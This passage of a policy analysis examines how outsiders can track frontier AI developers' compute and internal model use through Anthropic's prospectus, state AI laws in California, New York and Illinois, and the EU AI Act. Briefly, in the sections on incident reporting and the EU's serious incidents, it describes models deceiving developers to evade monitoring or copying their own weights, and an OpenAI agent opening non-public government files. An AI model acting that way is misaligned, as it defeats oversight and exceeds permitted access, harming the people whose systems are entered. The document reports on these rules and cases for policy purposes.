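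The $5.93 billion is a minimum for training, research and internal use combined, which limits how much it helps with the blind spot on internal use. Internal use might be a small part of that or most of it. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

To compare the spending with estimates of hardware, a tracker also has to turn dollars into chips. Suppose that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent. The first half of the year has 4,344 hours, so:

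$5.93 billion ÷ ($2 × 4,344) ≈ 680,000 H100-equivalents in constant use

At $3 an hour, the estimate falls to 455,000. Both prices are guesses, because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and does not disclose the split between them or the power they draw. The error is probably similar from one half-year to the next, so the trend should be more reliable than any single estimate.

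### Why the totals for future compute differ

Within a month, press totals for Anthropic's future compute spending ranged from $475 billion to $807 billion, although all of them came from versions of the same document. Most of the differences come from the contracts themselves, and the lower figures are not mistakes.

On 29 September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion from a confidential draft, in an article that appeared as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It listed six partners: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Elon Musk's xAI (up to $84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and AMD (about $20 billion). By 26 October some of these deals had grown and Anthropic had signed others. Tom's Hardware added up the contracts in the public S-1 and got $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch's estimate was also up to $807 billion. The two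 ends of the range fit together like this:

| Step | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | | $518.2 billion |
| Larger deals with SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI), Microsoft and Google | $52.9 billion | $571.1 billion |
| Deals with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | $85.9 billion | $657.0 billion |
| Google-designed chips for delivery in 2028–2031, at estimated cost | $125–150 billion | $782–807 billion |

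Reporters who left out some kinds of contract reached different totals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put cloud purchases alone at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays another tally from Kahn's magazine, of $542 billion to $567 billion.

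Some of these sums are minimums that Anthropic owes even if it leaves the chips idle, others are upper limits or estimates, and none is a debt in the ordinary sense. According to Reuters, about 80 percent of the $518 billion, the share left after excluding the xAI and AMD deals, was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The SpaceXAI contract, which includes the Colossus 1 lease, has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion. But if Anthropic gave its 90 days' notice as soon as the initial periods end in January and March 2027, it would pay for only about three more months, or roughly $9 billion at the full rate.

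Anthropic's October filing left the total for its own data center commitments blank. Companies often leave gaps in the first public S-1 and fill them in before they set the share price. IBTimes UK describes the total as redacted, though this was not a redaction in the legal sense. The amendment of 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. Ten days later, Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* put the figure at $900.9 billion, with about half of it due by 2030. Commitments with no fixed dollar amount came to another $150 billion to $175 billion.

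Even the highest press estimate was too low. The contracts that Tom's Hardware could name, excluding chips with no fixed price, came to $657 billion, about $244 billion less than the official total. Anthropic had mentioned other deals in October without describing them, and its total includes some non-compute spending. It may also count cancelable contracts differently. A tracker should use the final prospectus, dated 18 November, but keep the earlier figures with their dates to show how fast the commitments grew.

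### Who pays for the chips, and who has the votes

The owner of leased chips may be a little-known company. Under a $63 billion deal announced on the day of the S-1, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The new company will have legal title, but Anthropic will decide what runs on the chips. Broadcom bears much of the risk, because it will cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic stops paying.

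Share ownership is also a poor guide to control. Anthropic's seven founders together hold one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question. Each founder can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the listing before losing their say in that vote. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board. An outsider needs to know about both arrangements to say who could change Anthropic's direction.

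Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and has no votes. According to Mint's *Explained*, its stake can't exceed 12 percent, and it has neither a board seat nor an observer. But it has other kinds of leverage, because it supplies at least $110 billion of cloud services, lends money in stages as new computing capacity comes online, and sells Claude through its own cloud. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build competing models. Judged by voting rights alone, these three companies would appear nearly powerless.

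Filings provide less information about market power in the economist's sense, the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals. Anthropic's revenue is now public, but calculating market shares requires comparable figures from its competitors, and neither OpenAI nor Google publishes them.

### Warnings about AI research automation

Anthropic also told investors in its filings about AI research automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces later AI. In the amendment of 2 November, it warned that it might soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. ENTER.CO's *Anthropic* explains this definition as a doubling of the earlier pace of improvement, where AI could plausibly account for the doubling. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It also conceded that it had recognised earlier accelerations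 only after they happened.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again and said the threshold should be treated as already reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The change commits Anthropic to considering further safety measures under its own policy, but it isn't evidence that Claude can improve itself without people.

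Investors can sue over a false statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful than it would in a blog post. But shareholders sue over risks that a company failed to mention, and seldom over warnings that turned out too gloomy, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. The revision within eight days is harder to explain as routine caution, and is probably the more informative part.

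In any case, a threshold is of limited use for a time series because it can only show that the pace has doubled, not what it was in each quarter. Anthropic did give two figures that it could report again. In September, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Code is easy to count, but it is a weak measure of research. Auditors check the accounts but not claims like these, and no rule requires Anthropic to use the same measures in its next report.

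The sale of shares closed on 20 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and the next report, the first annual one, is due by the end of March 2027.

### Trying the method on other companies

The other party's filing can be a useful source on a deal. SpaceX, which merged with xAI before listing in June 2026, revealed its deal with Anthropic in its S-1 in May, five months before Anthropic published its own S-1. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. That is a little over a third of the maximum that Anthropic disclosed in October, after further agreements. SpaceX also wrote that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II. Official documents hardly ever link a model in training to a particular site. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX has been less precise since the listing on at least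 one point, the notice period.

Nvidia's reports show how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers but don't name them. In the quarter to July 2025, "Customer A" accounted for 23 percent of revenue and "Customer B" for 16 percent. Accounting rules require the percentages but not the names. As with export licences, the buyer may also be a firm that only assembles servers. If Customer A were a Taiwanese manufacturer that supplies Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, knowing its name would not be enough to establish who has the chips. Identifying Anthropic's customers is similarly difficult. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft, reports that two of them brought in 20 percent of revenue.

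The large cloud companies report their capital spending every quarter, and it is the best official measure of how fast they are building. But the figure includes much besides AI chips, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery vehicles. Companies also report remaining performance obligations, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned, which give a better clue to who is renting the computing capacity. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent, or about $280 billion, of its $625 billion in such contracts with business customers.

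A tracker has to rely on this kind of indirect evidence for OpenAI. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, but had not published a prospectus by the time Anthropic listed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027. Until then, its suppliers' filings can establish some of what it has agreed to buy, but not how it divides its compute or who controls its board. Adding up the suppliers' figures is also risky, because one supplier may report a minimum and another a maximum, and private suppliers report nothing.

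Smaller private developers disclose even less. When they raise money, they usually file Form D, a short notice that states how much they raised but contains no information about compute. Many foreign developers do not report to the SEC. DeepSeek and ByteDance are private. Tencent's shares trade in Hong Kong, as do those of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in January 2026. The Hong Kong exchange requires full accounts only twice a year. Alibaba is listed in New York, but as a foreign company it can file an annual report without the quarterly reports required of American companies.

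Diversified companies file everything the law requires but reveal little about their AI laboratories. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", together with other shared expenses, and does not publish separate accounts for Google DeepMind. If DeepMind were a separate listed company, it would have to disclose its spending on compute, its largest suppliers and probably its contract with Google. As part of Alphabet, it could run an unreleased model on hundreds of thousands of chips, and securities law would not require Alphabet to disclose this unless it was important to Alphabet's shareholders.

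## Internal use: what California, New York and Illinois require

Three states now require the largest AI developers to report something about the models they keep internal, which securities law mostly does not require. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and copy much of its wording. For internal use, all three laws give the state a summary of the company's own risk assessments, and that summary may contain no figures.

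### Which companies the California law covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training an existing model further. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

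A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to report on internal use. A laboratory with billions from investors but no products could therefore train a frontier model, use it only for its own research, and not have to report anything to California unless a serious incident occurred.

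California keeps no register of these companies. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers it, and none has to state its training compute. The state's Department of Technology cannot change the law's definitions itself, but by 1 January 2027 it must recommend whether to update them, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### What companies publish

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law sets a high bar for "catastrophic": a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

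- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

In its framework, the company must explain how it reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't define "extensively". If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone who saves every version will have a dated record of what each company promised, but not a measure of what its models do.

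Legislators weakened this duty as they revised the bill. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", while the final law requires them to describe how they "approach" a list of topics. The same revision added the internal-use summary, after legislators had already dropped a plan for outside audits starting in 2030.

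Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Many of these facts would appear anyway in the system card that developers usually publish with a new model, and the law accepts a system card as the report.

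Under this law, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use. Giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company that never releases a model therefore never has to report on it, and one that does release it need not say when its own staff started using it. Suppose two companies release similar models on 1 June, but one has used its model internally since May and the other since the previous November. Their reports would show the same date, so anyone tracking them could not tell that one company had used its model for a few weeks before its customers and the other for seven months.

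### The internal-use summary

One sentence in California's law comes closest to covering this blind spot. It requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule".

Most of the limits are in the first few words, which require the company to summarise assessments it has made but not to make any. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and it must follow that framework. But it writes the framework itself, so it chooses the method and, within reason, how often to apply it. An internal study of how much AI speeds up research would fall outside the duty unless the company treated it as part of a catastrophic risk assessment.

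"Internal use" is also undefined. It surely covers use by a developer's own researchers, but it is less clear whether it covers use by contractors or sister companies. The latter matters a good deal at a firm like Google, where an AI laboratory supplies models to many other parts of the business.

The company can also set its own reasonable timetable if it tells Cal OES in writing. The law doesn't specify what happens if Cal OES disagrees with the timetable. Two developers could file in different months and at different intervals, so even an official who read every summary might struggle to compare them over the same period.

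The duty does not require developers to report the number of models, users, AI agents or chips. A developer might have one unreleased model running as 1,000 agents in spring, and three such models running as 100,000 agents by autumn. If its assessors find the risk acceptable both times, it could legally send the same summary twice. A conscientious company might include the numbers, and a regulator would learn a lot from them, but other companies might leave them out.

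Developers file through a secure online portal. The Cal OES page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists critical safety incident reports, which members of the public can also submit, and periodic summaries. The page doesn't give the number of filings or name the filers, and no public count seems to exist. A developer on the default schedule would have sent about three summaries by early December 2026. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 is only required to cover incidents. For now, outsiders can't confirm that a particular company has filed.

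### Incident reports

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
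2. a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

Only the fourth can serve as a warning, because the first three require that harm has already occurred. The fourth's last condition leaves much to the company's judgement.

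Cal OES's reporting system must record the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The last item is the only information about internal use that the California law produces in a form officials could count. Because the threshold for qualifying is so high, the count may stay at or near zero for years.

### What New York and Illinois change

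The table compares the main duties. All three laws also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; internal-use duty only with revenue above $500 million | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
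| Internal use | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Same | Same |
| Deadline for summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred |
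| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; also the Attorney General for incidents |
| Statement of owners | None | Every two years, and after changes | Every year, and after changes |

New York's version of the internal-use duty is better for tracking because a developer can't choose its own timetable. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer request a different schedule, but the state has to agree. Current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If every developer files for the same quarters, officials can compare reports quarter by quarter, though the contents may still differ.

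The new office, called DIGIT, is small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect, although other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on it.

New York's law could miss some internal models because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state. If a company trains a model outside New York, runs it on servers in Texas and lets only its California staff use it, the law arguably doesn't apply. A few users in a New York office would probably be enough to make it apply. The law would almost always cover a released model, so the geographic condition matters most for internal models, which outsiders know least about.

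It is unclear when some of the Illinois duties start. The National Law Review says that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that many of its duties begin in 2028. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, however, only the frameworks and audits start in 2028. After the signing, Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) still listed internal-use summaries and 72-hour incident reports among the duties. These two duties therefore seem to start in January 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework on which the assessments would be based. California already requires a framework, so the gap probably makes little practical difference.

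The Illinois text also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. This is a small improvement for people who work with the data, because they don't have to retype it, but companies can still use different categories.

### What registration shows about owners

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, which California does not. New York has opened its portal, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027. DIGIT will publish a list of those that have registered, which will give trackers their first official list of companies that consider themselves large frontier developers. It will be worth asking why any obvious candidate is missing.

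The registration form covers ownership of the company but not chips or data centers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a privately held developer to list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from the shares, even if they are held in another name. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of at least 50 percent.

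OpenAI, which is still private, will have to name all its large shareholders. Anthropic is now listed, so it may have nobody to name. The law doesn't specify whether the 50.1 percent of votes that Anthropic's founders jointly hold counts as a 50 percent "interest" in the company. For listed companies, securities filings provide much of the missing ownership information. For private ones, the New York statement could be the only official record of ownership, if DIGIT releases it. The law requires DIGIT to publish the list of registrants without their contact details, but it is unclear whether the owners' names would be published too. Illinois uses nearly identical wording.

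### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. This seems like an incident that a reporting law should cover.

Only California's law was in force, and OpenAI is plainly large enough for it to apply. On what is known, California probably required no report, even if the agent ran on a frontier model. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and opening files on a government website is not tampering with model weights, so the first and third kinds of incident do not apply. The second would require a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind, deception, would have required a report only if the agent had misled OpenAI to escape its monitoring and this showed a materially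 higher catastrophic risk. The fact that the agent opened files it should not have establishes neither condition.

If the incident had qualified, the deadline would have depended on the day in August when OpenAI found out:

| | Found out on 1 August | Found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |
| New York or Illinois, 72 hours, had the law been in force | 4 August | 3 September |

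A report on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. It would have missed the 72-hour deadline whichever day OpenAI discovered the incident, assuming that OpenAI understood at once what it had found. But the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have made this incident reportable, because both states use the same four kinds of incident as California. All of the deadlines start only after a company discovers an incident, so they do nothing to shorten the six weeks or more that passed before OpenAI knew about this one.

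The report would also have gone to a state office in the United States. California's law lets state officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. It doesn't require the developer or the state to tell the owner of the computer system the agent entered, in Australia or anywhere else.

Other American laws fill some of the gaps. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). OpenAI isn't listed, and whether a data-breach law applied would depend on what was in the files and whose information it was. Merken and Scarcella find no general duty in the United States to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour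 before it has caused concrete harm. A tracker who relied on mandatory reports would have no entry for the Medicare case, so an empty incident register doesn't show that little went wrong.

### Whether to start with narrow duties

Supporters of these laws can reasonably reply to most of this that the laws exist to reduce catastrophic risk and were never meant to produce statistics. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who value SB 53 for the evidence it produces, call the law "a critical first step". They also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and the Medicare case suggests that the government currently does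 not.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law in the Assembly, likewise presented it as preparation for "greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action" in the governor's announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. This view has some merit, because a state that already has a portal, a list of companies and a few people who read the filings can add a question fairly easily.

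Critics think the states have already gone too far. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state laws and bills it considers harmful, and complained of "mountains of paperwork" and "unclear reporting requirements". The complaint about paperwork is weak for the internal-use duty, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write a summary four times a year of work it has already done, and to send much the same document to three states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing the three laws into federal law and then overriding the states. OpenAI would be unlikely to propose this if it found the duties crippling, though it may also hope to head off stricter ones.

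The complaint about unclear requirements is much stronger. Compliance lawyers have to guess what "reasonable schedule", "extensively" and "materially increased" mean, and anyone tracking the disclosures has to guess which interpretation each lawyer chose. A standard form with defined numbers would help both. California's legislators seem to have wanted something similar, since the law's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they did not standardize the reporting they required on internal use.

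Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, raises a different objection, arguing that risks in the industries that use AI deserve as much attention as the frontier models. This is a fair point about released models, since a hospital or bank may know far more than the developer about what a model does in its own operations. But hospitals and banks can't report on a model that its developer uses only internally.

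The risk of starting with a narrow requirement is that legislators never expand it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills under consideration in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. If legislators keep copying California's sentence on internal use, with its omissions, companies will have no legal reason to measure how much they use their own models.

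New York can avoid this most easily. Its law lets DIGIT make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, while California's law gives Cal OES no such power. The word "consider" is oddly cautious, and a company might go to court over how much it allows. Still, DIGIT would not need a new law to propose adding a few numbers to the quarterly summaries, such as how many unreleased models a company uses and how much compute they consume.

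## The EU AI Act: documentation of general-purpose models

The European Union already makes AI developers record some of the numbers that the American state laws leave out, such as how much compute they used to train a model. But most of these records stay with the developer until an official requests them, and the public sees very few.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and gives its developer further duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises all these developers.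 The Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes.

### How information leaves the developer

The Act creates four flows of information:

- technical documentation, which the developer keeps for the AI Office (Article 53 and Annex XI);
- information for downstream firms, the companies that build products on the model (Article 53 and Annex XII);
- a public summary of the content used for training (Article 53);
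- notification to the Commission of each model above 10^25 operations (Article 52).

Developers have to publish only the summary of training content, which exists mainly so that copyright holders can find out whether a developer used their work. The Commission's template therefore covers the kinds and sources of data, lets developers give the amounts in very wide bands, and omits compute.

The notification is the earliest of these documents. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the page *Article 52* in the Commission's online edition of the Act. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before they start a large training run. If a company begins such a run in March for a release in September, officials should know about the model roughly six months before customers do.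 The notification must also show that the model meets the threshold, so it will usually contain at least a rough compute figure.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published one yet. Even if the list contained only names, anyone who saved each version could count how many such models each company had on the market and see when they were added.

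The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as the same model, even if the developer sells them under different names, so a tracker's list would count training runs rather than product releases. The rule also affects who has to comply now, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027. A product launched this month could get the extra time if it comes from an old enough run, and outsiders often can't tell whether it does.

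### What the documentation contains

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its transparency chapter, which includes a Model Documentation Form. These are the items a tracker would most want:

| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request through the AI Office | Downstream firms, automatically |
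|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total operations, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | One of four ranges, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, or "N/A" | Same | Nothing |
| Compute for inference | Operations for a sample task | Same | Nothing |
| Parameters (the model's internal numbers) | Total, to two significant figures | One of eight bands | Same band |
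| Distribution channels | Each channel in the EU, with the level of access | Same | Channels open to downstream firms |
| Release dates | First release anywhere, and in the EU | Same | Same |

Developers don't have to publish anything in this table, and the Code only encourages them to consider whether they can. A research group could get the information that downstream firms receive by building a product on a model, but it might have to keep that information confidential, and it would learn nothing about compute.

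Training time is the most useful item for working out how much hardware a company had. A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so dividing chip-days by calendar days gives the average number of chips in use. The form's sample values include 90 calendar days and 200,000 H100-days:

200,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 2,200 H100 chips

The form accepts both values rounded to one significant figure, so the true number could be from about 1,600 to 2,900. That range is still better information than outsiders have for most training runs, but the form has no field for who owns the chips or where they are.

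The AI Office can also check the items against one another. At 40 percent of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. If a developer reported 10^26 operations and only one million H100-days, its chips would have had to run faster than their 16-bit rating. The AI Office could then ask whether the developer trained at lower precision or one of the numbers is wrong.

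People outside the AI Office can do much less. A common approximation for the compute of a model that uses all its parameters at every step is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The AI Office would have both figures and could calculate that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A downstream firm would know only that the model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters and, from the public summary, that the text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. The lowest total consistent with those ranges is 6 × 10^24 operations, so the firm couldn't establish that the model had passed the threshold.

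The bands are even less precise for the largest models. The top band is "more than 1 trillion parameters", so a model in it could grow tenfold and still be in the same band.

### Why there is no regular series

The AI Office can't collect these figures routinely. Under the Code, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at that time. National authorities have to go through the Office and meet the same conditions.

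Suppose the Office asks one company for its training time while looking into its security, and asks another for its energy use while looking into its documentation. Both requests could be proper, but the Office couldn't compare the two figures, and it would have none from a third company that had given it no reason to ask.

The Commission may be able to get around this through its duty to adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology changes. It could argue that it needs compute figures from every developer of a systemic-risk model to do so properly. If it made the same request each year, the answers would form a series. However, the power to request information is in Article 91, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as covering what is necessary to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A developer could reply that it had complied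 and that the Commission's need for statistics was a separate matter.

Developers that follow the Code must update their documentation and keep old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. If the EU later required companies to report these numbers, it could also require them to submit the stored versions, which would provide a series going back to 2025. The EU has therefore mostly dealt with the problem of unmeasured quantities for models, though developers that don't follow the Code may keep their records in another form.

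### The dispute over energy

Annex XI requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. On the form, they can write "N/A" for training energy if they can't estimate it because a compute or hardware supplier has not given them critical information, but they must then say what information is missing.

This exception matters most for companies that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, because the companies they rent from have the electricity meters. A Member of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the Code excused companies from a requirement of the Act. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The MEP then complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on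 guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she opened an inquiry, asked the Commission to explain its position and requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

The Commission responds that the AI Office will estimate the missing energy figure from training compute. That is reasonable if the aim is to know roughly how much electricity AI uses. But the complainant has the better argument for anyone who wants verifiable data on compute, because a reading from the landlord's meter could be used to check the compute figure, while an estimate derived from that figure can't.

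A standard method for measuring energy use would also help. The Act lets the Commission set one, but until it does, each company describes its own. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted developers and suppliers on how to measure energy across training and inference.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with red-team tests. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

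The Commission interprets "serious incident" more broadly than California does. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company. In California, stolen weights count only if someone dies or is injured. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports go to officials, and no rule requires a public count of them.

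The Code's safety chapter also requires developers to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months. The report covers the model's capabilities, evaluation results, safeguards, and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

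Developers send model reports without waiting for a request, so these reports are the closest thing the EU system has to a regular series. But they are mostly prose, and developers choose many of the tests themselves. An official could probably follow one company's progress across four half-yearly reports, but would find it harder to compare two companies.

Coverage depends partly on who signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, but they can use other ways to show the Commission that they comply, and these need not include a half-yearly report.

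### When an internal model counts

Most of these duties apply only to models placed on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as placement on the market, at least when the model is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" in the EU or when it affects the rights of people there.

An unreleased model is probably covered if a company uses it to answer support emails from customers in France or to rank applicants for jobs in Dublin. Coverage is doubtful for an unreleased model in California that designs experiments for its successor, because the company's current products would work without it and no European's rights are directly affected.

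Two exclusions make this case more doubtful. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the Act also exempts models that exist solely for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that AI research automation fits both. The Commission could answer that building the next commercial product isn't purely scientific, and the words "at least" would allow that answer. Until the Commission takes a position, using AI to develop AI may be largely outside the EU's rules when the model itself never goes on sale.

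A company could also release a smaller model made with the help of one it keeps internal. Suppose it trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations and never sells it. It uses 3 × 10^24 operations to have that model write private training data, and another 4 × 10^24 to train a small model on them. The Commission counts the compute for generating the data but not the compute for training the large model, so the total for the small one is:

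3 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 = 7 × 10^24

That is below 10^25, so the company would not have to notify the Commission of the small model unless its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. The Commission might argue that the large model was essential to a product on the EU market, but the company could reply that the large model was essential only to making the product and that customers never depend on that model.

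The rules work better for models that companies eventually release. The duties for systemic-risk models apply as soon as a model meets the condition, so the AI Office should learn about the model during training. If the company's staff use a stronger version from the same pre-training run, the Commission regards that version as part of the same model.

The Code also requires developers to run lighter evaluations during development, at points they choose. The model report must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing other models. This description is the closest the EU comes to asking about AI research automation, but it need not include numbers, and the AI Office may not receive it until release, when the company could already have been using the model for months.

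### The first year, and the first requests

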